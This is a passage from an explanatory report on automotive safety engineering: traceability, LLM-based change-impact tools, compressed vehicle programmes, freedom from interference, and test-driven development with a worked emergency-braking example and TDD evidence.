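aFAS was a research prototype, and the chapter does not measure how often commercial projects return to the concept phase. The reasoning behind it is convincing all the same, since nobody can assess the hazards of a function before there is a description of it. Graubohm and Maurer concede that a process without any repetition would be ideal, but they consider it unrealistic. They also note that teams can reuse large parts of the safety analysis and the architecture from one round to the next, provided that they know which parts are still valid.

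### Living traceability

Engineers usually use trace links to find out what a changed requirement affects, but the links are useful only if they are correct when the change happens. In many projects, engineers tidy them up shortly before an audit. The alternative is "living traceability", in which developers create, correct and delete links as part of their daily work. Steghöfer, Knauss and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems*, regard it as the foundation for agile safety work, and the three practitioners in their focus group explained why it is difficult in a large company.

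One difficulty is deciding what to link. A traceability information model defines which kinds of items a project links and what each link means. This choice determines which questions people can later use the links to answer, and changing the model is expensive. Yet the practitioners knew of no method for choosing a good model, so companies hesitate to commit to one.

It is more practical to link each detailed requirement to the general one it comes from than the other way round. A carmaker may have one general requirement to keep the car in its lane and a dozen detailed versions for different models and markets. If the general requirement has to link to every version, someone must edit it each time a version is added. A tool can work out those links from the ones in the detailed versions.

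In hazard analysis under ISO 26262, analysts usually examine one vehicle function at a time, so the safety requirements for lane keeping and emergency braking may not be linked. If lane keeping now operates at 130 km/h, the emergency brake may have to react earlier, but without those links an engineer tracing the change won't be led to the braking requirements.

It also helps to know which version of a requirement each reviewer approved, since a change may invalidate an earlier approval. An auditor needs a baseline, a consistent snapshot of all the requirements, designs, tests and links at one moment. A baseline is hard to produce when many teams keep their work in different tools and finish at different times.

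Suppliers add a delay. Steghöfer and colleagues describe a practice in which the carmaker sends a revised requirements document, and the supplier updates its own database and trace links by hand before it can assess the impact on its design. For the speed change, the radar, camera and steering suppliers would each have to do this.

When engineers can't tell how much a change will affect, they tend to file a formal change request as a precaution. The practitioners said their companies produce more change requests than necessary, each with its own steps and approvals. With good links, a tool could at least suggest which changes stay within one team. The study covered only three practitioners, one of them from a medical device company, so it shows what kinds of problems exist but not how common they are.

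### How well can software find the links?

Since 2025, several research groups have used large language models to check trace links, find missing ones or predict what a change will affect. The models save engineers work, but they make too many errors to replace engineers' judgement.

The best result is for a narrow task, checking links between requirements for diagnostic trouble codes, the fault codes that a mechanic reads from a car. The industrial partner of Niu, Pan and colleagues (2025) was spending several weeks a year doing this by hand. In *TVR*, the researchers gave a language model examples of correct and incorrect links and asked it to judge others. It was right about 98.87 per cent of 2,132 pairs of requirements, which leaves about 24 mistakes. It did less well at finding missing links, where 85.5 per cent of its suggestions were correct. All the requirements in the study followed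 one of four patterns of wording, and requirements about traffic behaviour are much less uniform.

Predicting the effects of a change is harder, and closer to what the lane-keeping team needs. *DRILS* (Etezadi, Darif and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include two General Motors employees, tested a system of cooperating language model agents on requirements for three automotive systems. Given a change request, the system found on average 87.1 per cent of the affected requirements (recall), and 76.3 per cent of those it flagged were affected (precision). At those rates, if a change affected 100 requirements, the system would find about 87, miss 13 and wrongly flag 27 others.

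A false alarm takes an engineer a few minutes to dismiss, but a missed requirement may stay wrong until someone notices it in a test or on the road. *TraceLLM* (2026), which describes a tool that proposes links for analysts to check, favours recall for this reason. It also mentions practitioners who worry more about false links, because they can undermine trust in the whole set.

When Etezadi and colleagues gave the agents a graph of the dependencies between requirements, the predictions' combined score for precision and recall rose from 77 to 81 per cent. Automation therefore works best for teams that have already recorded how their requirements depend on each other. Most older methods for recovering links have a similar limitation. According to *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery* (2026), all except those that simply prompt a language model need some of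 the project's own links as training data.

Results also vary a lot between specifications. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) reports that an earlier tool, ProReFiCIA, found 95.8 per cent of the affected requirements while engineers had to inspect only 3.4 per cent of all requirements. But on the three automotive systems used by Etezadi and colleagues, more than half of the requirements ProReFiCIA flagged were false alarms. A company would have to measure the error rate on its own past changes before relying on either tool. Newer language models may do better than GPT-4o, the 2024 model used for ProReFiCIA's main results.

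All these methods repair or query links after the fact. *ReqToCode* (2026) criticizes link recovery in general for this and proposes building the links between requirements and code into the code itself. That would suit living traceability, because developers would maintain each link in the same place as the function. It would help less with the links from requirements up to hazards and driving scenarios, which the speed change depends on most.

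### How far back a change goes

In a V-model lifecycle, a change requires little rework if the requirements above the altered part stay valid and the team can prove it. This is true of corrections to code that never met its specification and of most refactoring. Replacing a camera with one that has the same stated performance requires more rework. The safety goals stay the same, but the new camera may fail in different ways and in different weather, so engineers have to repeat much of the system's fault analysis and perception testing.

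The project has to return to the concept phase when a change affects what the function does, where it operates, what the driver must do, or an assumption behind a hazard rating. Raising the speed, letting the driver look away from the road, and adding a new type of road all require this. A test result that disproves such an assumption can also require it, even if nobody has asked for a change to the product.

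Returning to the concept phase does not always require much rework. If a carmaker lowers the top speed from 130 to 110 km/h, analysts have to reopen the item definition and the HARA, and they should check whether driving slower than the surrounding traffic creates a new hazard. But most of the test results remain usable, because the sensors and brakes have already passed tests in harder conditions. Extending the ODD takes more work, because the existing tests provide little evidence about conditions they did not cover.

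Teams can use this difference when they plan their sprints. A carmaker that expects its function to reach 130 km/h eventually could do the hazard analysis for that speed at the start and fit front and rear sensors with enough range, but first release the function with a limit of 60 km/h. It would pay for hardware that the first customers could not fully use, but raising the speed limit later would mainly require software, tests and a new approval rather than a redesign of the car.

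## How do shorter vehicle programmes affect safety work?

If a carmaker fits better sensors now so that a later release can use them, engineers need time to test those sensors in a real car before it goes on sale. Vehicle programmes are getting shorter, and much of the lost time is taken from the right arm of the V, where testers need finished hardware. Carmakers can recover some of that time by testing in simulation and by giving software its own schedule. But faster development also tends to bring more models, so every software update has to work on more kinds of car.

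### How long a programme takes

Chinese carmakers now develop a new car in about two years, while most established makers elsewhere have taken about twice as long.

- In China, electric car start-ups take 20 months on average to launch a model, according to figures from the consultancy AlixPartners in TechNode's *Global automakers must be agile in China over next five years* (2025). Engineers gave a similar range, 18 to 24 months, to 李, 郭 and 赵 (2026), in *解密“速成车”*, an investigation of "rush-built cars" for the Chinese business outlet LatePost. Their range is for an all-new model on an existing platform, meaning a set of basic parts that several models share.
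- Japanese makers typically take four to five years, according to The Straits Times' *Japanese carmakers to cut development times to counter Chinese rivals* (2026). Nissan plans to develop a sport-utility vehicle for 2028 in three years and one month, and later models on the same platform in two and a half years. Suzuki is aiming for about two years and Mitsubishi for three. These are all targets.
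- In Europe, Renault took 21 months to get its new Twingo from concept to production, and its chief executive wants the same pace for every model, as Auto Express reported. The Twingo is a small city car, and about 45 per cent of its components came from China, so a large car with automated driving may well take longer.
- For American makers, Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *China speed reshapes global vehicle manufacturing* gives a typical time of five years, but the same figure also covers Europe and Japan. It is too rough to show how any one American company compares.

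These figures measure development time from different starting points. McKinsey's *Automotive product development* measures from concept to launch and reports 24 months for China's new electric car makers and 40 to 50 for other companies. Some of the difference arises before engineering begins. 李 and colleagues were told that one traditional carmaker spent 18 months on market analysis alone. A company that models its specification on a current bestseller can skip most of that analysis.

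Development time is also different from the interval between models. Established carmakers have redesigned their cars about once every five years and their pickups about once a decade, according to Reuters' *How China's new auto giants left GM, VW and Tesla*. Reuters also reports that models on sale in China are on average 1.6 years old for Chinese electric and plug-in hybrid models and 5.4 years old for foreign brands. Average age differs from the interval between models too, because if a company replaced its models steadily every five years, their average age would be two and a half years.

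Then there is the time a car stays in use, often 15 years or more. Faster development does nothing to shorten it.

### What gets squeezed

If final validation takes six months, it takes up an eighth of a 48-month programme but a quarter of a 24-month one. If the company keeps all six months, it has 18 months for everything else instead of 42, a cut of 57 per cent. If it shortens validation in proportion, testers have three months to find the same problems.

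When carmakers shorten development, they can cut testing by a larger proportion than the overall schedule. An engineer at a Chinese carmaker told 李 and colleagues that the first prototype stage used to take eight months, with four for making parts and building cars and four for testing and correcting them. The stage now takes three and a half months, and in the most extreme cases less than one month is left for testing. The stage has shrunk by 56 per cent, but in those cases testing has shrunk by more than 75 per cent. In 每日经济新闻's *新规阻击“速成车”，合资新能源车加速入场* (2026), an engineer at a luxury brand says companies compress validation because design time is hard to compress.

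Prototypes may also be incomplete. 李 and colleagues describe a project that left out the seats because they seemed unimportant for early tests. Without seats, engineers could not properly tune the chassis, check for electromagnetic interference or test some of the software. A lane-keeping system that must check whether the driver is in the seat could not have been properly tested either.

Changes also become more expensive once a carmaker has frozen the design data and suppliers have started making moulds. A change can then mean new drawings, new moulds and repeated tests, and cost ten million yuan (about $1.4 million) or more. Yet the launch date usually doesn't move. If the HARA turns out to be wrong at this point, managers have a strong incentive to look for a software workaround, even when the vehicle needs a different sensor.

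Some start-ups save time by building the product first and writing the requirements afterwards, in effect starting in the middle of the V-model. For safety-critical software, this is not worth the time saved, because engineers who write requirements to match a finished product are unlikely to discover what it lacks.

### What can start earlier, and what cannot

A short programme does not have to mean less testing. Carmakers can start several kinds of work earlier or run them in parallel:

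- Simulation lets engineers try traffic situations before a car exists, although the results are useful only if the simulation matches reality. McKinsey estimates that Chinese makers do 65 per cent of their testing virtually, compared with 40 to 50 per cent elsewhere, and that more efficient testing and development can save 9 to 11 months.
- Virtual control units are programs that imitate a car's control computer. Developers can run the real driving software on them months before the first hardware sample arrives.
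- Reused platforms come with part of the safety analysis already done. A steering system that has already shown how it fails in one car will probably fail in much the same way in the next.
- Factory preparation can overlap with design. Renault began setting up production lines for the Twingo before it had finished the last prototypes, according to TechSpot, summarising an article in the Financial Times.

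Other work depends on physical objects or on the seasons. Nissan's finance chief told the Financial Times that getting from digital models to physical production takes about 12 months, which cannot be shortened. That is a quarter of a four-year programme and half of a two-year one. New sensors and control computers also go through several rounds of samples, and early samples may behave differently from those in customers' cars.

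Endurance tests take a long time because the cars must cover long distances. According to AlixPartners figures reported by TechSpot, Chinese electric car makers drive about 600,000 kilometres in durability tests on average, and foreign brands about 3 million. If each test car covers 500 kilometres a day, a fleet of 20 needs 60 days for the shorter distance and 300 for the longer one. A fleet of 60 could cover the longer distance in 100 days, but each car would have less time to age. Seals, connectors and camera mounts can deteriorate slowly, and a lane-keeping system has to keep its detection range as they do.

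Winter tests are the hardest to reschedule. A prototype that is ready in March instead of January may have to wait about nine months for the next northern winter, unless the company ships it to New Zealand or uses a climate chamber.

On 10 October 2026, four Chinese government bodies published a draft notice that would require at least a year of environmental tests, in the order cold, hot, cold, and at least 30,000 kilometres of reliability tests. Companies could use climate chambers or test somewhere with the opposite season if this worked as well as a normal road test, according to 东方财富网's *四部门发文 禁止“速成车”把车主当“小白鼠”* (2026). At 500 kilometres a day, one car could cover the distance in 60 days, so the year of environmental tests would constrain a 24-month programme more than the distance requirement.

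The draft also covers driving software. 刘 (2026) explains in *四部门收紧汽车新技术监管 新车须测完“两冬一夏”杜绝“速成车”* that companies would have to test driver assistance and automated driving in real cars, in everyday situations and in extreme, potentially dangerous ones. The requirements would apply to new models from 1 January 2027, though the notice was still a draft in mid-November.

Simulation can replace too much physical testing. One electric car maker reportedly tested a door handle 2,000 times and simulated the other 8,000 cycles of its endurance test, according to 설 (2026), in *中 신차 개발 5년서 2년으로 단축...안전·품질 검증 우려 커져*. That may be defensible for a well-understood hinge, but it would be much harder to defend for a new radar in freezing rain.

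### Giving software its own schedule

For a long time, carmakers bought many functions from suppliers as single units, with the hardware and software developed together. Software changes had to wait for the supplier and often for the next version of the car. Separating hardware from software lets a software team release every few weeks or months while the hardware changes every few years. McKinsey estimates that this shortens the time before production starts by 3 to 10 months, partly because less urgent features can follow in an over-the-air update.

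The separation usually starts with central computers. Older designs have separate controllers for areas such as the engine, the chassis and driver assistance. In newer designs, a few powerful computers run most of the software, and simpler controllers around the car connect them to nearby sensors and motors. Renault will use both designs side by side, according to Renault Group's *Tech-ready*. Xiaomi's YU7 centralises more than most cars, with one unit handling driver assistance, the entertainment screens, general vehicle control and the wireless connection. Wakefield, in an AlixPartners presentation, says this design cuts the number of controllers by 75 per cent.

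Independent schedules require both central computers and stable interfaces, which are fixed rules for exchanging data between the software and the hardware. For lane centring, the camera's own software could report the lane's position in metres, always in the same format. If the carmaker changes the camera, the camera supplier adapts the software that produces this report, and the path-planning code stays the same.

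The interface also needs a safety contract that covers the accuracy and delay of the camera's reports and what happens when the camera can't detect the lane. Suppose the old camera reported the lane's position after 40 milliseconds and the new one takes 90. The format is the same, but at 130 km/h the car travels another 1.8 metres before the software receives the lane's position. The path-planning team would have to test again even though its code had not changed.

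Hypervisors and containers both let different programs share a computer. A hypervisor divides the computer into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. The driving software can then run on an operating system designed for precise timing while the entertainment software runs on Android. A container packages a program with the files it needs, so a team can replace that program without disturbing the others. Containers need less computing power than virtual machines, but they share the core of one operating system, and a fault there can affect all of them.

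Nouri and colleagues report that flexible designs with central computers can let companies add new software without compromising the safety of proven software. This is true only if the new software can't interfere with the old, and engineers have to demonstrate that it can't.

### Freedom from interference

In ISO 26262, freedom from interference means that a failure in one element cannot cause a failure in another that would violate a safety requirement. Without it, all the software on a shared computer generally has to meet the highest ASIL of any part. A music player sharing a computer with ASIL D steering software would then need ASIL D development too, which would make releasing it every two weeks very expensive.

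One program can interfere with another mainly by overwriting its memory, delaying it, or sending it wrong data or none at all. A hypervisor is good at preventing memory overwrites. Delays are harder to prevent because virtual machines with separate processor cores and areas of memory often still share the connection to the memory chips.

Suppose the lane-centring software has to calculate a new path within 50 milliseconds. On its own it needs 30, of which it spends 18 calculating and 12 waiting for data from memory. An update to the navigation screen then introduces a bug that makes it reload the whole map continuously. The connection to the memory is now so busy that the driving software waits three times as long:

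18 + 3 × 12 = 54 milliseconds.

The path arrives 4 milliseconds too late. The navigation software has not accessed the driving software's memory or used its processor core, and the code for lane centring has not changed. One late path would probably do no harm, because the car can follow the previous one for a moment. If every path is late, the system has to shut down or hand over control, and an unexpected handover is itself a hazard.

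Engineers can limit how much memory traffic each virtual machine may cause, and reserve part of the fast memory close to the processor for the driving software. A watchdog, a separate timer that checks whether results arrive on time, can detect delays that these measures don't prevent. Testers should also run the driving software while other programs load the memory as heavily as they can. If the limit holds under that load, the navigation team can release updates without repeating the timing tests for lane centring. Without an enforced limit, any change to the navigation screen could in principle invalidate those tests.

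A function can also cause harm without this kind of interference if it is allowed to control another function. Transport Topics' *'China Speed' Is the Global Auto Industry's New Benchmark* reports that in February 2026, the driver of a Lynk & Co Z20 asked the car to switch off a reading light. The car switched off its headlights instead and then hit a roadside barrier, though nobody was hurt. A hypervisor would probably not have helped, since the voice assistant was evidently allowed to control the headlights. The company removed that permission in a software fix.

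Transport Topics also describes how quickly a company can change driving behaviour. A Leapmotor manager's car braked sharply and jerked sideways on a German motorway. The manager emailed the engineers in China before going into a meeting, and they had sent an update by the time it ended. A single meeting is hardly long enough to repeat the moving-car tests that a change to braking and steering would normally require, and the update might also have needed approval.

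### More models to support

Faster development lets carmakers launch more models. A BYD executive quoted in *Tougher road tests to raise NEV quality control* (Cao, 2026) said that Chinese carmakers launched 542 new and updated models in the first five months of 2026. 설 reports only 165 new models for the first half of the year. The counts probably differ because most launches were updates of existing cars, though an updated car can still have a different camera or computer.

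An invented example shows how the combinations add up. A carmaker sells four models, each with two possible sets of sensors and versions for three regions, which makes 24 combinations in each hardware generation. It stops supporting a generation once it is 15 years old. With a new generation every five years, it supports three at a time:

3 × 24 = 72 combinations.

With a new generation every two years, it supports eight:

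8 × 24 = 192 combinations.

If one set of regression tests takes eight hours, a single test bench needs 24 days for the first number and 64 days for the second. To finish within a week, the company would need 4 benches for the first and 10 for the second. The total grows further if some owners have skipped earlier updates, because testers must then check the update from several starting versions.

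Hardware can also change while a model is on sale. S&P Global's *China Speed and OEM responsiveness in crash performance and repairability* describes Chinese carmakers making engineering changes within weeks or months, when others might wait until a facelift. Most of these changes are small, such as better shielding, but a new bumper could affect the driving software if there is a radar behind it.

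Engineers group cars that behave alike at the interface and test a few from each group, together with the slowest computer and the weakest sensors, rather than running every test on every combination. This is reasonable if the safety contract at the interface is complete. The Chinese draft is stricter about environmental tests and would require the test cars to include all of a model's key configurations.

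Eventually new driving software will no longer run on the computers in the oldest cars. The carmaker can then stop adding features to those cars and send them only corrections, but it has to maintain the old software, its test benches and its safety case. When engineers find a dangerous fault in code that both versions share, they have to correct it and test the correction in each version.

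## How does test-first development work for driving software?

A carmaker that supports several generations of cars has to repeat regression tests for every correction, so it needs automated tests. Test-driven development (TDD) produces these as developers write the code. It works best where requirements clearly define the right output for every input, which is much harder for a learned component that recognises vehicles in camera images. TDD does not replace safety analysis or tests in the car, and the evidence that it reduces defects is mixed.

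### A brake request, one test at a time

Take an invented requirement: "The software shall request emergency braking when the time to collision falls below 2.5 seconds." The time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed, the speed at which the gap shrinks. A developer starts with a gap of 30 metres that is closing at 15 metres per second:

30 / 15 = 2.0 seconds.

The test checks for a brake request and fails because the function does not exist yet. The simplest code that passes is a function that always requests braking. To rule that out, the developer adds a second test with a gap of 60 metres, which gives 4.0 seconds and should not trigger the brakes. The function now has to do the division and compare the result with 2.5 seconds.

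The next test checks the boundary. A gap of 37.5 metres gives exactly 2.5 seconds, and the car should not brake because the requirement uses the word "below". If the code already uses "less than", this test passes without any code changes. The developer can check that the test works by temporarily changing the comparison to "less than or equal to" and confirming that the test fails.

The developer then considers inputs that could cause errors. If both vehicles travel at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and the software divides by zero, which crashes some programs and produces an infinite result in others. If the vehicle ahead is pulling away at 15 metres per second, the closing speed is −15 and the time to collision is −2.0 seconds. That is less than 2.5, so the car would brake hard for a vehicle that is moving away. The developer writes a test for each case and adds a condition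 that the closing speed must be above zero.

The last test uses a reading that the sensor has marked as invalid, a case the requirement does not cover. Braking on a false reading could cause a rear-end collision, but ignoring a real obstacle could be just as bad, so the developer should ask the safety engineers instead of guessing. Suppose they decide that the function must not request braking and must report a fault, so that another part of the system can switch to a second sensor or warn the driver. That decision becomes a new requirement with its own trace link and test.

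| Situation | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing fast | 30 m | 15 m/s | 2.0 s | Brake |
| Still far away | 60 m | 15 m/s | 4.0 s | Don't brake |
| Exactly at the limit | 37.5 m | 15 m/s | 2.5 s | Don't brake |
| Same speed | 30 m | 0 m/s | None | Don't brake |
| Pulling away | 30 m | −15 m/s | −2.0 s | Don't brake |
| Invalid reading | 30 m | 15 m/s | 2.0 s, but unreliable | Don't brake; report a fault |

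### From unit tests to ISO 26262 evidence

Part 6 of ISO 26262 highly recommends requirements-based testing at every ASIL, in which developers derive tests from what the software should do rather than from the finished code. TDD fits this well if developers record which requirement each test checks. The standard also recommends testing boundary values for ASIL A and highly recommends it for ASIL B and above.

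Engineers then measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests have exercised. The standard lists three measures for software units:

| Measure | What the tests must do | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Branch coverage | Take every branch of each decision | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
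| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Show that each condition can change the result by itself | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |

The finished brake function requests braking only if three conditions hold: the reading is valid, the gap is closing, and the time to collision is below 2.5 seconds. The first two tests, at 30 and 60 metres, give full statement and branch coverage because one triggers braking and the other does not. However, both tests would still pass if the developer had typed "or" instead of "and" between the first two conditions, and the car would then brake on invalid readings.

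MC/DC would reveal this mistake. To show that a condition matters, a tester needs two tests that differ only in that condition and give different results. For three conditions, this takes at least four tests. With only three, tests 1 and 2 could differ in the first condition, and tests 2 and 3 in the second. Tests 1 and 3 would then differ in both, which leaves no pair for the third condition. Four are enough here:

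| Reading valid | Gap closing | Below 2.5 s | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Brake | 30 m, closing at 15 m/s |
| No | Yes | Yes | Don't brake | The same values, marked invalid |
| Yes | No | Yes | Don't brake | 30 m, pulling away at 15 m/s |
| Yes | Yes | No | Don't brake | 60 m, closing at 15 m/s |

All four are among the six tests the developer has already written. In general, *n* conditions need at least *n* + 1 tests, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests compared with 1,024.

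Refactoring can change how many tests the code needs. Instead of dividing, the developer could check whether the gap is less than 2.5 times the closing speed. This removes the division by zero. The separate check on the closing speed is also unnecessary, because the comparison is never true when the gap is steady or growing. The function now has two conditions, so three tests are enough for MC/DC. The developer runs all six tests again to confirm that the behaviour is the same.

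A developer who writes code only to make a failing test pass will usually reach high statement coverage without extra effort. However, coverage measures only code that exists. If the developer had forgotten about invalid readings and vehicles that pull away, the function would be a single comparison, and the first two tests would fully cover it by all three measures.

### What passing unit tests leave open

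A unit test runs quickly on an ordinary computer and gives the function exact numbers. In the car, measurements arrive late, as with the slower camera described earlier. If a measurement is 100 milliseconds old, the software calculates 2.5 seconds when only 2.4 are left. Engineers have to measure such delays on the real control computer.

These tests also don't cover hardware faults. If a memory fault changed the stored limit from 2.5 to 0.5 seconds, the car would brake far too late, even though every test had passed on a computer without faults. Engineers therefore cause such faults on purpose to see how the system reacts. Part 6 highly recommends this method, called fault injection, for ASIL D units.

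A more serious problem is that the requirement itself may be unsafe. Suppose the car approaches a stationary vehicle at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second. It requests braking when the gap is 75 metres. With the half-second reaction time and the braking of 6 m/s² from the earlier speed example, it needs

0.5 × 30 + 30² / (2 × 6) = 90 metres

to stop, so it hits the other vehicle at about 48 km/h. The code does exactly what the requirement says and all six unit tests pass. Only an analysis of the hazard, or a test of the whole manoeuvre, would show that 2.5 seconds is too short at this speed.

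The developer may also misunderstand the requirement and make the same mistake in both the test and the code. Suppose the camera is behind the windscreen and measures the gap from there, but the developer believes it measures from the front bumper, two metres further forward. At a reading of 38 metres and a closing speed of 15 metres per second, the software calculates 2.53 seconds and does not brake. The gap from the bumper is actually 36 metres, which gives 2.4 seconds, so the software should have braked. The developer's tests would not reveal the mistake because they all rest on the same belief.

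A second person who writes tests from the requirement may notice the developer's error. In TDD, however, developers write the tests, while safety rules call for a separate tester. *Agile software development techniques to be proposed for validation* (Mohammed, 2024), a master's thesis that applies TDD to cruise control software, lists this conflict among the obstacles to agile work on safety-critical systems. A project can do both if an independent tester adds to the developer's tests. The problem returns if a language model writes both the code and the tests, because the tests may simply mirror the code, as *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) warns.

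### Acceptance tests before the code

Teams can also write tests first at higher levels of the V-model. An acceptance test for the brake function might read: "At 108 km/h on a dry road, the car approaches a stationary vehicle and stops without touching it." The product owner, testers and safety engineers can write this before any code exists. It will fail for days or weeks while developers go through many short TDD cycles at lower levels. In this case it would still fail after they had finished, and the team would discover that the 2.5-second limit was wrong. If the test runs in simulation, they could discover this within the first few sprints.

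Acceptance tests can even come before the detailed requirements. Wiecher and colleagues did this at the charger supplier KOSTAL with a method called test-driven modelling, in which engineers build an executable model of the requirements. Their starting point is what the customer or carmaker wants. The cycle resembles TDD:

1. Write a test for one of these wishes and run it against the model.
2. If the test fails, add or correct a requirement in the model.
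3. Run the new test and all the earlier ones.
4. Once they all pass, tidy the model.

The third step can reveal contradictions. For example, one requirement might call for emergency braking when a collision is less than 2.5 seconds away, and another might forbid automatic braking while the driver is pressing the accelerator hard. Each seems sensible alone, but if the driver is pressing the accelerator hard two seconds before a collision, the tests for the two requirements can't both pass.

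Wiecher and colleagues tried the method on timer charging, which lets a driver choose how full the battery should be by a certain time. They generated 111 tests from 57 functional requirements. One requirement was that the charger software must pass on the driver's settings once the driver has switched on the timer and entered a charge level and a departure time. They generated four tests from it, one with all three inputs and three that each left out one input. These tests follow the same pattern as the four MC/DC tests for the brake function, but they existed before anyone had written charger code from the model.

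The researchers also recorded where each test could run. One test had to read the time from a hardware clock inside the charger. It could run only on the software integration bench, because the system integration department's bench lacked the necessary access. If developers know this before writing the code, they can still add an interface for the test.

In a small evaluation, two senior managers who had worked on the original timer function gave their opinions of the method, and 11 master's students used it for a week. The managers thought it was worthwhile for large projects with several test benches but too much work for small ones. Nobody measured whether it saved time or prevented defects, and a charging timer is much simpler than software that has to handle traffic.

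### CarOLO: test-first driving in 2007

The CarOLO project used test-first methods to develop a complete self-driving car. From May 2006 to December 2007, a team at the Technical University of Braunschweig turned a Volkswagen Passat estate into "Caroline", an entry for the Urban Challenge. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran this race for driverless cars. *Software & Systems Engineering Process and Tools* (Basarke, Berger and Rumpe, 2014) describes the development process, which involved 32 people from five institutes. The race date was fixed, but DARPA's rules occasionally changed and were vague about road layouts, weather and traffic.

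The team combined elements of Scrum with Extreme Programming, an agile method that emphasises testing and frequent integration. Each iteration centred on a story card, which described a driving task and its measurable goals. The team turned the card into tests before writing the driving function, an approach it called "simulate first". For a junction, the steps would be roughly as follows:

1. Engineers design a virtual test drive through the junction and a matching one for the real car.
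2. They choose or write validators, small programs that watch the simulation and report a failure if, say, the car leaves its lane, drives too fast or gets too close to another vehicle.
3. They add the new tests to the existing ones. The old tests should pass and the new ones should fail.
4. Developers extend the driving software in small steps until all the tests pass.
5. The team repeats the drive in the real car. If something goes wrong, it first reproduces the error in simulation as a new test, and then corrects the code.

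For individual functions, the order was less strict, and developers wrote the unit tests alongside the code. They later added more simulation tests to check how the software moved between internal states.

The team used continuous integration, and developers also ran the tests themselves before checking in their code. Each automatic build usually ran several thousand tests, looked for memory errors, recorded coverage and measured computing time. If a single test failed, the whole build failed and the developer received an email. At night, the servers ran thousands of simulation tests on the new versions. A simulated drive through a whole city took a few seconds.

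A separate team tested the software in the real car, usually with a new release every week. *Engineering Autonomous Driving Software* (Berger and Rumpe, 2014) estimates that a single junction test needed several cars and people and took at least 15 minutes to set up, run and check. The earlier paper estimates about five minutes. Even at five minutes each, testing 1,000 junction situations once would have taken more than 80 hours, so the team tried many of them only in simulation.

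The simulator was fast partly because it left out much of the car. It gave the decision-making software a list of nearby objects instead of raw camera or radar data, so these tests could not show whether Caroline would recognise a vehicle. The simulator also controlled the clock, and developers were not allowed to read the computer's time directly because a simulated minute might last only a fraction of a second. Berger and Rumpe later wrote that the team had no formal way to describe scenarios, which made new virtual tests harder to set up.

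More than 85 teams entered the Urban Challenge. DARPA inspected the cars in operation in June 2007 and admitted 35 teams to the semifinal, where the cars had to merge into moving traffic, park, and handle junctions and blocked roads. Caroline was one of 11 cars to reach the final on 3 November 2007, but was not among the six that completed it.

This is a good result for a university team with 18 months and a fixed deadline. It shows that tests written early, frequent integration and simulation can work for driving software that has to handle other traffic. But there is no way to tell how much the tests contributed, because no second team built the same car without them.

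CarOLO also offers little evidence about series production. The team built one car for one event on a closed former air base, and the decision software ran on ordinary computers. The team drew its design diagrams only on paper, as a basis for discussion. A carmaker would need a full safety lifecycle, hardware that lasts for many years, and evidence that an assessor could follow without having taken part in those discussions.

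Its successor, Stadtpilot, went a little further towards that. *Development of Software for Open Autonomous Automotive Systems in the Stadtpilot-Project* (Reschka, Böhmer and colleagues) describes a car that drove itself in normal traffic on part of Braunschweig's inner ring road in October 2010, using about 130,000 lines of C++. The team used Scrum within a process adapted from the draft of ISO 26262. Each new driving function went through what was in effect a small V before it was used on the public road: requirements, an impact analysis, design, code, unit tests, simulation and a closed track. But a safety driver could take control at any moment, and the team did not carry out a full risk, hazard and fault-tree analysis.

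Other teams have used TDD for embedded software, which runs on a computer built into a device. *Embedded TDD Cycle* (Ahman and Punkka, 2011) reports that Schneider Electric's fire security team had used it for three years, with automated unit tests, acceptance tests in simulation and tests on the real hardware. *TDD for Embedded Systems* (2015) describes tools used for the software that controls a Brazilian nanosatellite's payloads. These accounts show that TDD is feasible when software depends on special hardware, but they don't show whether it gives better results than other ways of testing.

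### Does writing the test first make software better?

The best-known evidence in favour of TDD comes from a 2008 study by Nagappan and colleagues of one team at IBM and three at Microsoft. For the Microsoft teams, the researchers chose projects under the same senior manager and compared teams that used TDD with teams that did not, according to Microsoft's *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths*. They counted the defects per thousand lines of code before release. Kelly, in *Study on benefits of TDD*, reproduces the results by team. For every 100 defects in the comparison team's code, the TDD team had the following number in the same amount of code:

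- 61 for IBM's device drivers;
- 38 for Windows;
- 24 for MSN, Microsoft's internet service;
- 9 for Visual Studio, a programming tool.

InfoQ's *TDD Improves Quality* (2009) reports that managers estimated TDD added 15 to 35 per cent to initial development time, although the teams believed lower maintenance costs made up for this. The differences in defects are large, but the researchers did not assign teams to TDD at random. Teams that choose a demanding method may be more careful anyway, and the compared teams were writing different code. The device drivers, which are the closest of the four to car software because they control physical devices, had the smallest improvement.

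Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems. In an early one, which *TDFlow* (2025) summarises, George and Williams split 24 professional programmers into two groups. The TDD group's programs did 18 per cent better on functional tests, but the group took 16 per cent longer. Rafique and Mišić later combined 25 controlled experiments published between 2000 and 2011. According to *An Empirical Assessment on Affective Reactions of Novice Developers* (2019), their overall results were mixed, and the academic studies showed better quality but lower productivity.

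Many studies compared TDD with a process in which programmers tested only after writing the whole program. In TDD, programmers write each test before the code, and they also work in small steps. To separate the effects of these two differences, some researchers compare TDD with iterative test-last development, in which programmers also work in small steps but write each test just after the code.

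*A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 2020) compared test-driven development (TDD) with iterative test-last development in 12 experiments with 411 participants at eight universities and four companies. Participants had two and a half hours for each task, such as writing a program to calculate bowling scores or move a vehicle around a grid with obstacles. The researchers measured each program's quality by counting how many of about 50 hidden tests it passed. Iterative test-last development did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Professionals lost more quality with TDD than students did, perhaps because they found it harder to change their habits.

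Santos and colleagues also list 36 earlier studies, with results from 39 per cent worse to 267 per cent better with TDD. Only four of the studies with a numerical result compared TDD with iterative test-last development. Their results were −3, −3, +2.5 and +96 per cent, so writing the tests first made almost no difference in three of them. Much of TDD's reported advantage may therefore come from working in small steps, or from testing during development at all.

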